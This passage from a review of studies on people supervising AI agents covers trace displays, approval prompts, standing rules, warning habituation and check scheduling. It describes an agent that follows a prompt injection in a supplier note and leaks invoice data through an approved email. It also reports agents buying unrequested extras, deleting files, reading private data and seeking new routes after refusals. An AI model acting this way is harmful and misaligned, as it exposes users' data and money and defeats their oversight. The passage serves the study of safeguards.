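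Sometimes people notice a problem and let it pass. In the first study, one participant saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough, which is a reasonable decision about how much accuracy a recipe list needs. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." That decision was riskier, because the participant couldn't tell how much the unofficial source had affected the answer.

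### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a full redesign with 12 new participants. The redesign kept the trace and added the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the matching text and screenshot. Requirements got a green tick if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if this was unclear, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted them. Each participant judged four finished answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

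Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of the data:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages for the new and original displays, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. *J* is slightly less than 1 and corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For example, when participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the original. The difference is 1.18, *s* is about 1.34 and *J* is about 0.96, so *g* is 0.85.

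| | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. The new display may therefore have helped participants find errors sooner, but it didn't help them find more.

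The increase in confidence is the most worrying result, and the checklist's green ticks may partly explain it. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account of its actions. If the agent wrongly reported applying a filter, the checklist showed a tick beside that requirement, so participants saw the mistake marked as verified. The ticks would be more useful if a program checked the page again, though that program could also make mistakes.

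All three effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The interval for time is consistent with no effect, and the interval for confidence ranges from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could also use an ordinary browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

HANSEL, which Zhang and colleagues built, lets people work with the evidence behind an agent's answer. A language model picks out the relevant pages, and the software reopens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters restored. In one case, an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched Highland Park, a separate city. With HANSEL, a user could see the wrong location, change it and get new results, still filtered for students and sorted by price.

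Fourteen people from a university each checked eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They alternated between HANSEL and a display with the agent's answer and links to its sources. When they reached the correct answer, they averaged 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the links, and they rated checking with HANSEL as less effort. They got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the links. As in the Microsoft study, the clearest gain was in speed.

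A live page could help users most in judging an agent's choice of sources. In the hotel example, the reopened results page would show the traveller that the site listed 212 hotels in its own order, which a screenshot of Hotel A would not. HANSEL can still miss a page, since its model found only 86% of the pages the researchers considered relevant, and it cannot reopen a site the agent never visited.

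In the three tests that compared displays, the researchers asked participants to check the answers, at least half of which were wrong. People using an agent at home aren't asked to check, and a better agent makes fewer mistakes for them to find. Some of the Microsoft participants admitted that they would check less thoroughly in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate people's vigilance, although people might check more carefully when spending their own €414 than when reviewing an invented family's aquarium passes.

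### Checks that could not find the fault

Checking more carefully helps only if the check can expose the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 36 programmers and a coding agent. The team included Pattie Maes, who argued for agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman.

Each participant completed six short programming tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it made an error that the supplied tests caught. In the remaining two, the researchers had planted a silent error, which those tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

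One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges and refunds, and the planted error made the code ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again might well show nothing wrong. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible, but it wouldn't expose the error either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers traced what happened in 71 attempts at tasks with a silent error:

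- In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests.
- In 40, the checking addressed a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, it produced evidence that could reveal the error.
- In 30, the participant recognised the error from that evidence.
- In 26 of those 30, the participant also fixed it. Two more participants fixed the error by another route, for a total of 28, or 39%.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants had checked in some way, often by running an existing example or telling the agent to check its own code, but none of these checks could have revealed the fault. These participants needed a better idea of what to test. In five other attempts, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realise what it meant, and a clearer display might have helped. In the remaining four, the participant recognised the error but didn't manage to fix it.

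Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the error in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their sense of how thorough they had been was a slightly better guide to whether they had missed the error, at least when each rating was compared with the same person's other ratings. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the error, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others.

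The traveller can make the same kind of mistake. Even a careful reading of the confirmation page won't reveal a hotel that the agent overlooked. To find one, the traveller would have to search independently, perhaps by picking a hotel near the square on a map of central Lisbon and checking whether the agent had considered it.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If browsing is similar, someone who knows that Lisbon hotels charge a city tax is more likely to notice when it is missing from a total than someone who often uses web agents.

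Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent errors before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They were no more likely to check after the feedback, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

An obvious failure also made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with failed tests, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. If the drop is real, users of an agent that usually succeeds will get few reminders to stay alert.

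Because the researchers planted the errors, they knew exactly what each participant had missed, which is seldom possible in ordinary use. But success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which errors they chose. It doesn't estimate the share of real mistakes that programmers catch, let alone the share that web users would catch.

### Taking part without judging better

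*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent more accurately when they help to plan and carry out the task, as advocates of shared work might expect. The study recruited 248 people online, far more than in the studies of displays. Participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, for six simulated tasks that included exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan.

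The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted how the agent had carried it out.

He and colleagues tested whether this trust was calibrated, meaning that people trusted what was sound and distrusted what was flawed. Each judgement scored 1 if it was calibrated and 0 if it was not. For plans, the average was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Three of the six original plans were sound, so a person who trusted all of them without reading them would also have scored 0.50. The scores for execution were a little higher, at 0.64 to 0.66. Involvement made no significant difference to calibration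 for plans or execution.

The averages for individual tasks suggest that people trusted nearly everything. Participants averaged between 0.75 and 0.97 on tasks with sound plans but only 0.03 to 0.27 on those with flawed ones. He and colleagues think the flawed plans were convincing because they were neatly organised and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

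However, these scores make people look more gullible than they were, because the researchers counted any plan below their top rating as flawed, even if it often worked. The plan for repaying a credit card debt counted as flawed, but trusting it wasn't foolish, since the agent completed the task correctly for 78% of the people who couldn't intervene.

The currency task, which was to buy euros and sell dollars, is better evidence of misplaced trust. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The agent failed for everyone who couldn't edit the plan, yet more than half of them trusted the result. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions. The tutorial had explained how steps became actions, but the step "buy euros and sell dollars" looks complete to a person.

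Taking part in the execution helped on the Japan trip, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. Even with that control, most people let the wrong itinerary through. Editing could also do harm when the plan was already sound, as it was for the alarm task. People who could change that plan succeeded 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for those who couldn't.

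Participants who could intervene also reported more mental effort and less confidence, while the new display in the Microsoft study made people more confident. Neither group became much better at telling whether the agent had gone wrong, so a user's confidence is a poor sign that an oversight design works.

The task was a simulation with invented accounts, and participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan and each correct result. People might read a plan more closely if it involved their own money. A better model would drop fewer transactions, though its remaining bad plans could be just as neatly written.

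### Preventing a mistake or catching it in time

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) sorts developers' supervision of software agents into four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing the result. Monitoring and review work only if someone recognises the problem, but limits and plans can prevent mistakes that nobody would have spotted later.

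Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found a similar divide when 48 people supervised agents on live websites. They compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how the user and agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping it to the same degree.

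This fits how a plan works. A traveller who writes "don't sign me up for anything" in the plan may avoid being enrolled in a loyalty scheme without ever seeing the form. But if the plan doesn't cover a problem, such as preselected insurance, the traveller still has to recognise it while the agent is filling in a dozen other fields.

Planning can help even though He and colleagues found harm when people edited good plans. Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions, while He and colleagues scored plans and results against a correct answer. A plan could keep an agent from making unwanted purchases and still contain a badly edited step.

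Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that people with a control available stepped in only when they saw that their judgement was needed, which supports Passi and Singh's point about pause buttons. Participants rated no single strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences between situations were in how much people trusted the agent.

Even someone who notices a problem may not be able to stop or fix it in time. In the currency task, participants who realised during execution that a transaction was missing could no longer add a step to the plan. One of the Microsoft participants found it hard to go back to a problem after missing it the first time. Summer Yue saw at once that OpenClaw was deleting her emails, but she couldn't stop it until she reached her computer.

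CowPilot gives its user up to five seconds to object to each step. In the Microsoft study, the people who correctly identified a wrong answer took about four minutes to do it. Judging one click is easier than judging a whole answer, but five seconds is little time to discover that the click depends on a mistake the agent made ten pages earlier. Reviewing a finished task avoids this time pressure and suits a recommendation, which the user can still reject, but it is much less useful for a non-refundable booking.

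## Do approval prompts and standing rules protect users?

An approval prompt makes an action harder to miss, but the user still has to decide which actions to refuse. Standing rules are meant to reduce that work by settling some decisions in advance. In two experiments from 2026, people using these controls approved many actions that went beyond or against their instructions.

### One day, three designs

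Yan had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant sorted an inbox, got its user to the airport and finished planning a trip. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride, served those goals. The other seven were overreach: it called the airport to confirm the flight, added $12 of travel insurance, bought a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleted an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages and announced the trip publicly.

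Each participant used one of three designs. Some approved or refused each action. Others used automated review, in which a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user. The rest set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fit none of these categories, so they went ahead without a prompt.

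| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), though this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Nearly all required actions went ahead under every design.

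Rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Judging by Yan's figures, writing them took about half a minute per person. People write a rule only once, so the savings could grow over weeks of use.

The automated reviewer in this experiment was weaker than the one in Claude Code because it could only allow an action or ask the user. It asked about all seven cases of overreach and only three of the required actions, but participants approved almost half of the overreach. Blocking those ten actions instead would have stopped all the overreach and also left the user without a ride to the airport.

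Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, because Yan counted these actions as overreach whether or not the participant was happy with them. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport, and a traveller might well want $12 of insurance once somebody mentions it. But participants had said beforehand which kinds of action they would never want an assistant to take. People in the rules group later saw prompts for 56 such actions and approved 24. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, but the prompts did not stop them from exceeding limits they had stated a few minutes earlier.

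### Why "ask" settles nothing in advance

The rules mostly worked as participants set them. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

Choosing "ask", the middle option, only postpones the decision. "Ask before deleting" protects users only if they decide well when the agent attempts a deletion, which is also true of a system with no rules, whereas "never delete anything" stops the deletion even if they are tired or distracted. The sixteen people who chose "ask" for all four categories faced 13 prompts instead of 18, and their rules blocked nothing.

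Participants had sensible reasons for avoiding firmer rules. A ban on deletion would also have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary, which was part of the task, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions across the group. Reading private information was the only category in which "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, since both actions in it were overreach. But participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

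People with rules were more willing to approve overreach when a prompt appeared, which is harder to explain. They approved 67% of it, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with automated review. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because people who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and so didn't see a prompt for it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the rules group let through 60% of all overreach even counting the actions that "never" blocked. The rules group didn't rush either, spending about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group asked to approve every action. Writing rules may have made people feel that the dangerous actions were already dealt with. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, and says the study can't identify the cause.

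The study also cannot isolate the effect of writing rules, because the three systems Yan compared differed in how many prompts people saw, when they made their decisions and how broad those decisions were. The four broad rules Yan tested performed worse than the alternatives, but narrower rules might do better. More than half of the rules group joined in a later round of recruitment that assigned everyone to that design. When Yan left those people out, the gap with the group that approved every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, though only 16 people with rules remained.

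Yan suggests that software could watch for patterns in a user's answers and propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person the user has approved several times. In the Lisbon hotel example, the rule "never buy extras" would stop the insurance purchase and still let the agent book the room. Participants in the experiment couldn't write such rules, so their benefit is untested. Rules would also be less reliable in practice than in the experiment, which used categories Yan had checked by hand. With the language model's labels, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

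### What repetition does to a warning

Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, and those who saw the most prompts also refused the most overreach, so the experiment offers no evidence that 18 prompts tire people. Research on security warnings covers longer periods and shows a clear effect of repetition.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and automatically compare later warnings with that model. If a later warning seems similar, they rely on the model instead of reading the warning. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues review, participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its content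 changed.

Vance and colleagues followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The students had instructions to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. They refused 87% of these apps at the start. By the end, the rate fell to 55% when the warning always looked the same, but only to 76% when its appearance kept changing.

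The students were probably also getting bored with the task, but both groups had the same task, so boredom doesn't explain why a changing warning worked better. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation could also be a problem for agents that ask only before consequential steps. Asking rarely should slow habituation, but a couple of prompts per booking could still become routine for someone who uses an agent every day. In a separate laboratory test, Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over a working week.

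Habits that people formed elsewhere can also make prompts less effective. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that look or work like them, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A web agent that uses the same box for "Open this site?" and "Pay €414?" may therefore train its user to approve the payment.

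By 2019, more than 60% of popular European websites showed cookie notices, and users had quickly grown tired of them, according to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). But seeing them more often made little difference to people's choices in *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), which controlled the notices that 563 Americans saw for a week. People who could see one every ten minutes chose much the same as people who saw at most one an hour. The question is nearly the same every time, and many people seem to have a standard answer. When the design didn't push people towards any option, over 60% of choices were to accept everything.

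Farronato and colleagues also estimated what would happen if people made this choice once, in the browser, instead of on each site. Each user would be better off by about $3.70 a week than with the best possible notices, mainly because of the time saved. A single browser setting works where Yan's "ask" rules failed because users don't have to answer the same question again. A standing choice is also safer for cookies than for payments, since a wrong answer about cookies seldom does much harm, while a permanent "allow" for payments could be expensive.

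Most evidence on habituation to AI agents comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had written for public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise.

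Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, which weakens their argument that a reviewer with well-founded trust would have kept commenting as much. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support habituation more directly. Software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping their review when short of time.

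### An invoice file that passes every check

A user who reads every prompt carefully can still approve something they have forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent is allowed to read the invoices, create files and email the auditor.

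The agent opens a note from a supplier that contains a prompt injection. Following the injected text, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks normal. But sending the file would give the auditor the data the user wanted to hold back. To notice this, the user would have to connect the attachment with the earlier copying step and the wording of the original request.

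Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure, whereas a local failure is visible in the proposed action itself, such as an email to a forbidden address. Standing rules like those Yan tested would not help against cumulative failures, because each step belongs to a category the user has good reason to allow.

The same thing could happen in a hotel booking. A traveller tells the agent not to give the hotel their home address. Early on, the agent copies the traveller's details, including the address, from an old booking confirmation into a guest profile. Twenty steps later it asks, "Submit guest profile to Hotel A?" The traveller expects the hotel to need a name and an email address, and says yes.

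### Four prompts for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help people catch such failures. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four prompts. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe, some locally and some cumulatively.

The basic prompt had only a short description of the action. A more detailed one added the exact content of the command, including the file and the recipient. The log version also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done in chronological order. The last version, called a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the effect of the action. It placed the user's restriction at the top and the exact file and recipient below it. A statement just above the buttons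 explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. The ledger didn't indicate whether this broke the restriction.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
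| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the basic prompt to 39 with the log. Rearranging the same facts into a ledger reduced the number to 29, but this further drop could be due to chance. The adjusted difference is 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People were also about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. In the Microsoft study, by contrast, the redesigned display had made people more confident in their mistakes.

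The ledger did not help with failures that depended on a chain of earlier steps. With both the log and the ledger, people approved 7 of 30 such requests. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files before it reached the attachment.

Better prompts also have drawbacks. People took twice as long with the ledger as with the basic prompt, found the work harder and refused more legitimate requests. These drawbacks matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are unsafe. If ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests than the basic prompt. People would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and, at the median times, spend nearly five more hours reading. Few people would keep that up, and habituation would probably reduce the benefit.

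### What a prompt has to show

A user can judge a request only if the prompt describes its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 31 involved approval prompts that told the user too little. A typical prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A web agent's request to "click" can be just as uninformative.

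The four prompts suggest that a prompt should quote the limit the user set, name the exact item and recipient, and explain what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. Software should take these facts from its own record of events, because an agent that has followed a malicious note may describe its actions wrongly. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that a prompt should show whether the user could undo the action, so that deleting a draft and deleting a whole mailbox don't look like the same request. The prompt should also make clear what happens if the user closes it. In Farronato and colleagues' survey, 52% of people wrongly thought that closing a cookie notice rejected the cookies.

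Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that supplies such facts by tracking where each file comes from. If *L* stands for the set of sources behind a file, then for a new file made from several inputs,

*L*(new file) ⊇ *L*(input 1) ∪ *L*(input 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(input *k*).

The new file inherits all the sources of its inputs, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices even if its name looks harmless. The link alone doesn't prove a violation, because a legitimate table of totals would also come from the raw invoices. So the monitor also checks whether the agent followed the user's instructions when making the file, and it reports "unknown" if the record has gaps.

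Such a monitor can also act as a gate and block a forbidden action without asking anyone. In tests with two small open models, the agents completed a forbidden action in 110 of 240 runs that contained an attack. With the gate on, that fell to 13, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 of 240. This reduction is far larger than any that prompts achieved with people, though the tests were different. The monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with a complete record, but only 51 when the researchers removed part of it. A web agent that reads an email in one tab and types into a form in another could easily leave similar gaps in the record.

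Commercial agents rarely offer this kind of enforcement. Michael and Roesner, in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), compared research proposals with five commercial products and found that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely control. Hossain and colleagues suggest instead that the gate settle the clear cases and the user see only the "unknown" ones, with a note of what is missing.

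Even a very good prompt would leave some problems. A clear description of the $25 lounge pass doesn't protect a user who finds it tempting, and an agent that keeps proposing extras can work much like a salesperson. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another route after a refusal, and the next request may look different enough to be approved. If the software's summary is wrong, a user who trusts it is worse off than one who had to read the log. Even an accurate summary can draw only on what the agent did, so it would leave out the 207 Lisbon hotels that the agent never opened.

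## When should an agent stop and ask?

If people stop reading prompts that come too often, an agent should interrupt only when doing so is worthwhile. Developers can choose when it should interrupt by comparing the total time that different schedules of checks would take, or by training a model on records of when people stepped in.

### What a check costs and saves

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and filling a shopping cart. Most participants went through the same four stages. They first confirmed whether the final screen looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by reading the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from there. Seven of the eight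 disliked checking only at the end.

An intermediate check takes time even when nothing is wrong, but it leaves fewer steps to search and redo when something is. Zhou and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*i*, *m*) × [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *F*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

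where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first error could fall, and

- *C*(*j*) is the time the user takes to confirm the state of the task after step *j*;
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the agent gets every step from *i* + 1 to *j* right, found by multiplying the success probabilities of those steps;
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time from verified step *j* to the end of the task with the best choice of later checks, and is zero after the final check;
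- *Q*(*i*, *m*) is the probability that the first error falls at step *m*, meaning that the steps before it succeed and *m* fails;
- *D*(*i*, *m*) is the time for diagnosis, in which the user inspects steps *i* + 1 to *m* one by one;
- *F*(*m*) is the time the user takes to tell the agent how to correct step *m*;
- *R*(*m*, *j*) is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*;
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the onward time from the step before the error, which is now the last verified step.

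A check always follows the final step, so a program can find the best schedule by working backwards from that check. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time wherever the checks fall.

### A task with two steps

Suppose the agent has to set the dates for a hotel and then book a room with free cancellation. Count each use of time as 1 unit, but leave out correction time, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the check comes. The user follows the same policy after each restart, and a step can fail again when the agent redoes it.

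It helps to start with the time that remains once the user has verified step 1, here called *L*. The user spends 1 unit confirming step 2. If it is wrong, diagnosis takes 1 unit, redoing the step takes another, and the user is back at the same point. If each step succeeds 90% of the time,

*L* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *L*), so *L* = 1.2 / 0.9 = 1.33.

A user who checks after each step goes through this process twice, which takes 2 × 1.33 = 2.67 units.

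Now let *E* be the time for a user who checks only at the end. The first error falls at step 1 with probability 0.1. Diagnosis then takes 1 unit, redoing both steps takes 2, and the user starts over. The first error falls at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In that case diagnosis takes 2 units, redoing takes 1, and only *L* remains. So

*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33) = 1.69 + 0.1*E*, which gives *E* = 1.69 / 0.9 = 1.88.

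If a worse agent gets each step right only half the time, *L* = 1 + 0.5 × (2 + *L*) = 4, so checking after each step takes 2*L* = 8 units. Checking only at the end takes *E* = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + *E*) + 0.25 × (3 + 4) = 4.25 + 0.5*E*, so *E* = 8.5 units.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 units | 2.67 units |
| 50% | 8.5 units | 8 units |

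The two policies take equally long when each step succeeds about 62% of the time. If only time matters, better agents therefore need fewer checks.

The same pattern appears in a 16-step image-editing task that Zhou and colleagues simulated. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only the final check when each step succeeded 99% of the time. When some steps were less reliable than others, the checks clustered around those steps.

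Some current agents may be close to the point where a single check is enough on short tasks. The top OSWorld score is about 90%, and an agent that completed 90% of tasks with 16 equally reliable steps would get each step right more than 99% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the best *WebArena-Pro* score, 62.3%, would correspond to about 97% per step. At that rate, a check halfway through would still save time, given the times used in the image-editing simulation. It is harder to leave an agent unsupervised on long tasks, because even at 99% per step it would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

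### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues compared the two policies with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. For each kind of task, participants did one trial with checks where the formula placed them and another with a single check at the end. The agent's error came at the same point in both trials.

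Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. Tasks also took 13.54% less time with them, averaging 229 seconds instead of 265. The saving was largest for shopping (17%) and smallest for image editing (7%). It varied even more with when the error occurred. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

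The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. With the success rates that Zhou and colleagues used to place the checks, an agent would finish about a third of its tasks without an error, and extra checks would only slow those tasks down.

How much time checks save the user also depends on whether they have to wait while the agent works. Participants in the study did have to wait, and running the agent took up 78% of the average trial, compared with 13% for confirming and 9% for diagnosing. Someone who does other things in the meantime loses less when the agent has to redo a step, but may lose more each time a check interrupts them.

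Participants also didn't always want checks where the formula would put them. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the agent often failed at it. They wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, but the formula doesn't account for importance.

### Unclear answers and irreversible harm

Zhou and colleagues make four assumptions about the task and its user:

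- Every result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, and so reviews the agent's steps from the beginning.
- An error spoils later steps until someone corrects it.
- Once the user has verified a step, all the earlier ones are correct too.

The formula also assumes that the user recognises every error a check reveals, but people often miss them. When they do, the check takes time without saving any.

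The first assumption is hard to apply to booking a hotel. In two of the hotel trials that Zhou and colleagues watched, participants failed to identify an error, partly because it was unclear what counted as one. For example, the agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport. It is similarly unclear whether Hotel A's twenty-five-minute walk makes it a wrong choice. The probability of success is undefined until the traveller decides what "near" means, so the formula can't be used before then.

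The risk of irreversible harm can make an earlier check worthwhile, even when the right answer is clear. Suppose the room in the two-step example is non-refundable, and booking it for the wrong dates is as bad for the traveller as losing *H* units of time. With 90% reliability, checking only at the end still saves 0.79 units. But it also lets a wrong date reach the booking an average of 0.11 times per task (0.1 / 0.9), which adds an average loss of 0.11 × *H*. The check after step 1 is therefore worthwhile if *H* is more than about 7 units. If a unit is ten seconds, that is just over a minute, which few people would value at €414 or more.

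A check after step 2 would also come too late to prevent a mistake in the booking itself, so the user has to approve the booking before the agent makes it. Zhou and colleagues suggest weighing money and risk as well as the effort of redoing a step, and considering compulsory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says an agent should ask if any one of three conditions holds: its chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. An agent that is 99.9% sure would therefore still ask before making a non-refundable payment.

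Compulsory checks before irreversible actions need not be frequent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and the irreversible share could be higher for an agent that mainly shops and sends messages.

### Learning from when people step in

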